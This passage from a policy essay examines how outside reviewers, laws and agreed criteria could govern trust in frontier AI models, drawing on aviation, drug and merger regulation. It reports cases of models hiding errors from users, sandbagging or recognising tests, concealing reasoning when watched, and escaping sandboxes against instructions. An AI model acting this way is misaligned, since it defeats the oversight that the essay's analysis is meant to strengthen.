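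In both accidents, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare conditions at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Key FAA staff did not learn how much the system had changed. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's work on MCAS was adequate.

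In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who reviewed the company's work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. The House transportation committee, which published the figure in 2020, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Delegation has a strong practical defence. Flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it, and in 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The crashes show how an approval can stay in force after the design it was meant for has changed, though they don't prove that FAA staff would have caught the flaw if they had delegated none of the plans. An outside reviewer might let the laboratory's model rank small variations of known methods,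 and the laboratory might then use it to rank entirely new ones. If the laboratory's own staff decide whether a change is big enough to report, the reviewer may never learn that the original approval no longer fits.

### Who would decide under current laws and proposals

Amodei models his proposal for regulating AI on the FAA, but he would have outside parties do the testing. The table compares his proposal with the main American laws and proposals as of early December 2026.

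| Measure | Who reviews | How often | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator working with the company | Not fixed | None | Signed 29 September; voluntary |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private verification organisations and registered auditors | – | Rules for reviewers | Signed into law in September |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Independent auditors | Yearly | Audit of compliance | Law; audits start in 2028 |
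| Federal FRONTIER Act | Federally licensed private verifiers | At least every six months | Verifiers report; the Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders | Bill in committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's proposal | A government agency or authorized private evaluators | For each model above a computing threshold | Government can block or reverse a release | Proposal |

The heads of six technology companies signed the one-page Accord with President Trump. Reuters notes that it contains no rules for how reviews should be done. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements with four evaluators as meeting its commitments under the Accord. The Accord requires so little that this claim is hard to dispute, and a company could comply by doing much less.

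California has begun to organise the supply of reviewers through two laws on independent verification organisations, which are private groups that the government licenses to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The policy non-profit Fathom introduced the idea in 2025. SB 813 creates a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators would depend on the laboratories for revenue and might start approving whatever they were shown. A registry makes reviewers easier to find and hold to account, but it does not by itself require developers to hire one.

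Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of whether developers comply with the state's safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Yearly audits are better suited to reviewing company practices than individual models.

Of the measures in the table, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do most to create standing reviewers. As introduced, it would require developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could ask for unredacted records, systems and staff at any time. It would have to cover internal use of models as well as public release, so it could examine the laboratory's judge. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have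 to file a new report without waiting for the next scheduled one.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it could not stop the work itself but would refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then temporarily suspend a model's development, release or internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The developer could seek a quick hearing and then go to court. This arrangement has most of what a fast decision needs. But an unreliable judge of alignment methods would probably not count as an imminent catastrophic risk, because the harm would come later, through the models it helped to train. In that case, the verifier could only recommend corrections.

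The bill seems written to allow for a shortage of reviewers, since the duty to retain a verifier would start a year after the government first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If six companies met the thresholds, their half-yearly reports alone would total 12 a year, enough to overwhelm the single team in the queueing example. The reports would follow a schedule and several verifiers could share them, so the waits should be shorter than the formula gives. But the government could also order extra assessments after an incident, when several companies might need them at once.

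The licensing rules address Freedman's worry about easy approvals. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had not fixed it. It could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. Both rules should make verifiers more careful, but revoking a licence would remove a trained team from an already small field, perhaps when technology was changing fastest.

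Anthropic's proposal is the only one in the table with a routine gate, but a gate on release would not cover a judge that the laboratory uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a similar gap in a rival House bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which came days before the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

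Neither House bill has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 19 November his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power might allow officials to act on an unreliable judge before the danger became imminent. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own audit requirements, but the revision would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not yet released the revision's full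 text.

A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. That probably makes Trahan's version the more likely starting point. Under the original timetable, the government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, developers a year from the first licence to retain a verifier, and the verifier up to six months to report. If Congress passed a bill with that timetable in spring 2027, the first compulsory report might not arrive until spring 2029.

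## Can criteria agreed in advance shorten the decision?

Before reviewers can find that a model is trustworthy enough for a job, someone has to decide what "trustworthy enough" means. Settling this can take longer than the tests, and much of it doesn't depend on which model is under review. If the developer and the reviewers agree on the criteria before a request arrives, the reviewers then only need to check whether the model meets them. This may not reduce the total work, but it leaves less to do after the request.

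METR's ready-made questions helped in the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators and OpenAI had not agreed beforehand what would count as a complete set of records. They were still settling that halfway through.

The two sides can also agree on a fair standard more easily before they know whom a strict one will hurt. A laboratory whose model has just failed a test has a reason to call the test unfair. A laboratory that knows the criteria can also run the checks itself and delay its request until the model passes.

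### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold sets the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model can do something dangerous. The developer names the dangerous ability, then chooses tests that would reveal it and the safeguards it requires. The developer then tests each new model and may not proceed with one that reaches the threshold until the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

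In August 2026 OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, without waiting for proof. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company extended a strict monitoring rule to all use of Astra that involved tools. Under the rule, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI made the decision quickly, but carrying it out took longer. A significant number of Astra's workloads stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI reported substantial costs and delays to its research.

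OpenAI both wrote the threshold and interpreted the evidence, and no test score can settle whether a route to harm is "unprecedented". These thresholds also don't measure whether a model can be trusted. A high score on hacking tests suggests that a model is dangerous, but a model with a low score could still be a dishonest judge of alignment methods. For the laboratory with 1,000 methods to compare, a threshold is more useful for deciding when an approval should lapse than for deciding whether to grant it.

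In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds for laboratories, which would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether monitors can still detect unsafe behaviour. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, the essay doesn't specify where the first limit would lie, who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach. Reviewers and developers are most likely to disagree on those points, so the proposal would not yet save much time.

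### Safety cases

Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. To build one, the developer starts with a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to use as a judge", divides it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers can go straight to the claim they find weakest and see how much of the argument depends on it.

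Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment as eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. The report supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the current models, and the company's alignment tests. In two of the four, the report concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four claims justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness, and a model that was good at hiding its aims might undermine several of them at once. Reviewers can find that problem in an afternoon if the argument is laid out this way.

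OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on 29 September. They cover reinforcement learning and rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the recommendations:

- Developers should clean training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks.
- They should track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress.
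- They should attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, to find ways out.
- They should store records of what AI agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Their monitors should be able to alert a person on call and pause a run automatically.

Outsiders could check several of these quickly, for example by trying to alter a stored record or by setting off a false alarm and timing the pause. But the guidelines do not cover internal deployment, so a laboratory could follow all of them and still have no safety case for using the model as a judge. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

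In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It concedes that requirements such as safety cases slow its releases. Safety cases therefore add work for a developer that would otherwise have written nothing, but they save outside reviewers the time of reconstructing the developer's reasoning before they can criticise it.

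A well-organized argument can still rest on poor assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of every serious threat, that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that the testers got the model to do its best. They thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions. Anthropic's report states one of them explicitly in its seventh claim, that its analysis of threats is sufficient. No checklist can confirm that claim, but reviewers at least know the argument depends on it.

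### Apollo's four claims

In a claim-based review, outsiders test a short list of statements that they have agreed with the developer. Apollo Research will do this in its four-month pilot at OpenAI, with access limited to what the claims require. The four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces, come to this:

1. The training gave models no incentive for subversion, which means working covertly against the developer's intentions.
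2. "Strong" evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke a failure, don't bring subversion out.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI was using the model internally.
4. If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would be "detectable".

The list fits the principles in Apollo Research's case for outside assessments of training. Apollo argued that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming. It said outsiders should also examine saved versions of the model, the training data, the rewards and the developer's response to warning signs, or else verify the developer's own safety claims. Apollo's published norms also bar staff with a financial interest in the company from a review, and rule out work that would misrepresent its results.

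Reviewers need different evidence for each claim. For the first, they can look at rewards and at how the model changed during training. This is a current concern at OpenAI, which, according to UA.News, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo can test the second claim with its own experiments and the third with logs of staff using the models. The fourth claim supports the others. If Apollo found that a model could subvert its developer without leaving a trace, it would have to discount much of its evidence for the third claim, because clean logs would mean little.

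Knowing the claims from the start should save Apollo a lot of preparation. But OpenAI's wording doesn't define how strong "strong" evaluations must be or how often monitors must succeed for reasoning to count as "detectable", so Apollo and OpenAI could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a claim was true. The list also leaves out other reasons for distrust. For example, a model that was perfectly loyal but bad at judging alignment methods could satisfy all four claims.

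### Criteria for the laboratory's judge

For its own trust decision, the laboratory needs evidence of competence as well as honesty. It and its reviewers might agree on these criteria, whose numbers are invented:

| Criterion | Evidence | Who checks | Result that means no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects unsafe methods | 3,000 secret cases in which reviewers planted a serious flaw | Outside reviewers | It approves even one |
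| It judges equally well when it does not suspect a test | Similar cases hidden among its ordinary work | Embedded evaluators | It makes clearly more errors than in the open test |
| Training did not reward biased verdicts | Training data, rewards and saved versions | Embedded evaluators | Rewards for biased verdicts, or missing records |
| Monitors notice sabotage | 100 verdicts that testers corrupted on purpose | A second outside team | Monitors miss more than five |
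| The laboratory can reverse a bad choice | A drill in which staff withdraw a winning method and every model trained with it | An outside observer | The drill takes more than a day |

Much of this can happen before the laboratory asks for a decision. Evaluators can examine training while it is under way, and staff can practise the drill with an older model. Writing 3,000 flawed methods that a good judge should catch might take months, but reviewers can also do that in advance.

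The laboratory's model gives 1,000 verdicts in a weekend, so the open test would take about six days. The hidden cases could run over the same period if the model practised on old experiments whose verdicts nobody would use. Embedded evaluators might then need little more than a week, instead of one week for testing and another for writing, because writing the report would mostly mean filling in a table that both sides had already accepted.

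### How many clean runs are enough?

Testing takes a minimum amount of time because reviewers need enough runs to put a limit on the failure rate. If a model fails independently in each run with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The table gives the time this takes if 300 runs can be done at once.

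| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time for 8-hour tasks | Time for week-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8 hours | 7 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 80 hours | 70 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 33 days | Nearly 2 years |

At the recent pace, the best score on the Epoch index rises by almost three points in 70 days, which is about the limit used in the earlier examples for when a finding about one model goes out of date. At twice that pace, the finding would be out of date about halfway through the test. With ten times as many computers, the laboratory could finish 3,000 week-long runs in a week, but the test could not be shorter than a single task. The minimum test time therefore rises as developers trust models with longer tasks.

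A rule that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 3,000 runs on average, a third of the allowed rate, would still fail the test about 63% of the time. Reviewers could allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,700 runs for the same confidence. And if the laboratory retrains the model to fix a failure, the count has to start again because the earlier clean runs came from a different model.

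Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 might not be low enough for a judge that gives 1,000 verdicts a round. Some serious failures are much rarer. Last summer Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had reached real systems outside the test, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would contain no such case about 94% of the time.

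The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they seldom are. Every run uses the same model, so a blind spot that appears in one run is likely to appear in similar runs. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction for clustered data divides 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 190 independent runs. Those could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 65, rather than 1 in 1,000. Adding new scenarios would help much more than repeating the old ones.

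The cybersecurity incidents are an example of clustering. Irregular, a company that provides such tests, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same underlying problem in one scenario. Reviewers who omitted that scenario could have run the others indefinitely without finding the problem.

Test runs also may not resemble real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative about settings researchers haven't tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model instructed to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the problem, however many times testers ran it.

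### When a test stops working

Models can become too capable for a test to measure accurately. In 2026, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If a rule had required new safeguards at 40 hours, METR could not have told whether the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic had similar trouble with biology, where the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026).

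Reviewers should have harder tests ready before the best models approach the limit, but they may not manage it. The criteria should therefore state in advance that an unclear result counts as reaching the threshold, which is how OpenAI treated Astra. This rule will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set of tasks that models can master. But Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

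Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. In March 2025 Apollo tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 would deliberately do badly on biology questions if a high score would lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. In 33% of runs of one version, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, according to eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test*. In one case it prepared several wrong answers, then decided that this was probably a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly. Anyone who saw only its final answers would have judged it too favourably. The model is old, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

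Counting how often a model mentions being tested, as OpenAI's guidelines suggest, misses the times it recognizes a test without writing that down. Reviewers can get better evidence from test cases hidden in ordinary work and from records of real use, although a capable model might learn to spot the hidden cases too. If the model's error rate differs between the open test and ordinary work, reviewers should give little weight to the open test.

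Some tests make models look worse than they are. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one well-known case, Anthropic researchers set out to make a model commit blackmail and kept closing off its other options. Such a test can show what a model can do, but not how often it would do it. Agreeing on criteria early helps because testers have to write down what they expect to find, and what they will compare it with, before they see any results.

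Developers will train their models to meet criteria they know about, which can be useful. OpenAI built new tests from the failures of its long-running model and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. But once a developer has trained a model on a test, a good score is weaker evidence about situations the test doesn't cover. The danger is greatest when the criterion concerns a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide reasoning that looks harmful. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning during training.

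Reviewers could publish the criteria for assessing the laboratory's judge and keep the test cases secret. They would have to replace any case that the laboratory had seen and check the training data for leaks. This work would continue indefinitely, and it would increase if new models arrived more often.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A company that writes its own criteria can also change them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped the automatic pause on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if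 a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that the US government had become less willing to regulate AI. Anthropic also argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. According to TuttoTech, co-founder Jared Kaplan said that stopping while others continued could let the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

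Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the company's openness but thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements harder. Both can be right. A clause that allows changes makes a change legitimate, but it also means outsiders should never have treated the pause as certain.

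The competitive argument is a reason to reconsider what happens after a model fails, but not to change what counts as failing. A company could keep the standard of evidence fixed, report that its model did not meet it, and explain why it was going ahead anyway. The new policy goes some way towards this. Mowshowitz describes its regular risk reports as an attempt to be candid about the overall risk, even when a model adds little to the danger that rival models already pose.

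The policy also led to goals with deadlines and tests. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to develop an internal method for defeating its chemical and biological safeguards, one at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal on 6 October. The goal was specific enough to check, although Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

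Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. Some revision is useful, because fixed criteria would outlast the tests they depend on. For a trust decision, the version should be fixed on the day the laboratory requests a review, and any change should apply only to later requests. An outside body should hold the agreed text and approve changes. A company could still ignore the result, but it could not change the standard to turn a failure into a pass.

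Shared standards would also reduce competitive pressure. OpenAI says that it paused training in September without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. If the same criteria applied to every leading developer, a company that failed them would have less reason to fear that others were passing an easier test.

### What still needs judgement

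Before they have seen the model, reviewers and the laboratory can agree on which methods it may judge, what records the laboratory must keep, how many test runs the model must pass and what an unclear result means. They can also name the person who decides and set the level of capability at which an approval lapses.

Criteria agreed in advance can't settle whether the test cases still resemble the work the laboratory wants done, or whether a strange verdict is a slip or part of a pattern. They also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's long-running model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured, and the company found out only because it was watching limited internal use. A rule that approved every model with passing scores would have given OpenAI no reason to stop this one.

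Agreed criteria make it easier to refuse quickly than to approve quickly. If the model approves even one unsafe method in the first hour of testing, the reviewers can reject the model that day. If it passes every test, they still have to ask what the tests left out. They should be able to refuse at that point, provided they give written reasons and, where possible, turn those reasons into a criterion for the next case. But they should not be allowed to waive a failed criterion, because the pressure to do so will be greatest when the laboratory is waiting for an answer. At Davis-Besse, the nuclear regulator let the plant keep running past the shutdown date the regulator's own staff had proposed.

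How long this takes will depend on how new the case is. If the laboratory has retrained an approved judge with the same process and wants it to rank the same kinds of methods, a day of discussion after the tests might be enough. If the laboratory has changed how the model reasons, or wants it to judge methods unlike any in the test cases, the reviewers may have to rewrite the criteria first, which would lose most of the time saved by agreeing on them early.

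## What happens when review has a time limit?

A time limit on review can be a sign-off deadline, which sets the longest time reviewers may take to decide, or a waiting period, which sets the shortest time a developer must wait before taking a step. The two have nearly opposite effects. Suppose the laboratory that wants its new model to judge 1,000 alignment methods asks for a review. Under a 30-day deadline, the reviewers may have to answer with half their tests unfinished, whereas a 30-day wait gives them the full month even if the laboratory wants an answer by Friday.

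A waiting period can also become a deadline for reviewers. If the laboratory may start using the model on day 31 unless someone objects, a finding on day 32 comes too late to stop that. The rule for what happens when time runs out therefore matters at least as much as the length of the limit.

### Who has to act when time runs out

If the time limit passes without a decision, the rules can let the developer proceed, require it to stop, or extend the review. The table shows who bears the burden in the first two cases.

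| | Developer may go ahead without a decision | Developer may not go ahead without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off deadline | Reviewers must find a problem quickly. The developer gains if evidence reaches them late. | The developer must supply convincing evidence quickly. Reviewers can refuse by doing nothing. |
| Waiting period | Reviewers have a guaranteed minimum, but must object before it ends. | The developer must wait and then persuade. Reviewers have no date by which they must answer. |

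An extension only postpones the choice between the two columns. Its effect depends on who can request an extension, on what grounds, and how often.

American drug law used to be in the top left cell. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended its review. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were poor. For more than a year she repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. By late 1961 doctors in Germany had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. That October Congress changed the default, so that companies needed FDA approval before selling a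 new drug.

Kelsey kept the drug off the market by finding a new reason to object every 60 days. A reviewer with less patience or a longer queue might have let a deadline pass without objecting.

How often time would run out on an AI review depends on how busy the reviewers are. For the single team in the earlier queueing example, which can do μ reviews a year and receives λ requests, the share of cases still undecided t years after the request is

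e^(−(μ − λ)t).

The table gives this share for a team that can do 12 reviews a year.

| Time limit | Undecided at 6 requests a year | Undecided at 9 requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 79% | 89% |
| 60 days | 37% | 61% |
| 90 days | 23% | 48% |

If the default is approval, these shares of models would go into use without a finding, and if it is refusal, the same shares of developers would still be waiting for an answer. A second team sharing the queue would cut the 61% to about 18%.

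The formula assumes the team gives each case the time it needs. Real reviewers with a deadline would probably cut their longest reviews short, so fewer cases would run out of time but more would get a hurried answer.

Developers can also go ahead when reviewers finish without reaching a conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra found that it detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. No rule required OpenAI to withhold the model after an inconclusive review, so in practice the result had the same effect as approval.

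### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best evidence on decisions made under time pressure comes from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It aimed to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months (later ten) and 90% of priority applications within six. A drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses a deadline, and reviewers can meet one by sending the company a list of deficiencies. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the agency has a strong reason to finish on time.

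*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examines new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2005. After the FDA began reviewing drugs under deadlines, approvals bunched up in the weeks just before them. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal figure is wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are withdrawn.

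FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the same journal. They reported finding no statistically significant link in the agency's own records. The researchers corrected their data and said the pattern remained.

The comparison has another weakness. A drug with worrying side effects may reach the deadline because it takes longer to review, and it might have caused the same problems whenever the agency approved it. Comparing deadline approvals with all other approvals cannot rule this out, because the others include many easy cases that the agency approved early.

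*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 re-analysis by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, looked at safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings. It again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the deadlines may have caused this by cutting short the discussion late in a review, when reviewers weigh the remaining doubts and decide what to tell doctors about the risks. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is still observational and the size of the effect is uncertain.

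The deadlines may have been worthwhile even if they led to some bad approvals. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000. The fees also paid for many more reviewers, so this result does not show what a deadline would do without extra staff.

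AI reviewers who still have doubts in the last weeks before a deadline should find it as easy to say "not yet" as to say yes. They need that option more than FDA reviewers did, because they are likely to leave the hardest question, whether a model is hiding something, until last.

### How other regulators handle the limit

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) examines how American agencies respond when Congress tells them to act by a certain date. A deadline speeds up the work, but to meet it an agency may take staff away from tasks without deadlines, skip public consultation or do a thinner analysis. An agency that misses the date seldom loses its power to act, since a court will usually just order a decision by a new date.

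Congress sometimes backs a deadline with a harsh default, which lawyers call a hammer. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages. If the agency did not finish the last group by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer put the remaining untreated waste in landfills. The agency issued the rules that day. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay had a reason to want the rules finished. A refusal default would also give an AI developer a reason to hand over its records promptly.

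Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If the authorities do nothing, the companies may merge. If the authorities ask for more information, the companies cannot merge until 30 days after both have supplied it, so answering slowly delays the merger. The authorities ask for more information in only about 2% of notified mergers, which keeps the process quick for the rest. But the authorities have to go to court to stop a merger.

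Even the extra 30 days can be too short. Under the Federal Trade Commission's model agreement for difficult cases, companies promise not to merge until 60 to 90 days after they have supplied the information. Companies can also give reviewers more time at the start by withdrawing their notification and filing it again. They often prefer this to a long request for documents, so both sides treat the legal limit as a starting point for bargaining.

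The system works because most mergers are harmless and the authorities can usually recognise the harmless ones from a short filing. Nobody can yet recognise harmless AI models this way. A review body that cleared 98% of models after a first look would need much better evidence that the first look caught the dangerous ones.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The NRC may pause this period only if the applicant causes the delay. The order enforces the deadline by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can charge the applicant. If the NRC misses the deadline, the reactor is not automatically approved.

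In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, rather than the 27 months they had planned. The commissioners granted a construction permit in March 2026. But the review had started a year before the order, so the deadline can explain only part of the speed. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the reactor, and it will take years of operation to show whether faster reviews miss anything.

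A fee cap also gives the NRC an incentive to stop asking questions, because once it reaches the cap, every further question costs the agency money. External reviewers of AI on a fixed fee would face the same incentive, and faster research would strengthen it by giving them more to ask about.

### The wait that Amodei proposes

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a waiting period. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which could use the model for safety work during the wait.

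The purpose of the wait is to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People could use the wait to study the new model before it began work on the next one.

Anthropic will start with a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period. Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so the company has not promised to keep the wait permanently.

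Under the legal version, as in merger law, the company may use the model when the 60 to 90 days end unless someone has stepped in. Another of Amodei's principles would let regulators step in by blocking the training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Reviewers would have guaranteed time, but the regulator would have to act before it ran out.

How hard that would be depends on the law's details. Under a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October, only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, an independent blog post from Tech Trenches. The department would have had to ask a federal judge and show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If Congress combined the November wait with the October bill's test, reviewers would have up to three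 months to study each model, but the government could rarely act on what they found. In his essay, Amodei envisions broader powers, with thresholds that could block a model even when the danger was not imminent.

The exemption for safety work would cover the trust decision that most needs review. A laboratory should be able to study a new model during the wait and use it to find security holes. But judging alignment methods is also safety work, so the laboratory with 1,000 methods could have its model start judging them on the first day, under either the legal wait or Anthropic's own, and then use the winning method to train a successor.

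### What reviewers could finish in 14, 60 or 90 days

The table compares the three periods with external reviews completed in 2026 and with the earlier testing calculation, in which a laboratory runs 300 week-long tasks at once. The last column gives the failure rate that reviewers could rule out with 95% confidence if the runs were independent and all succeeded.

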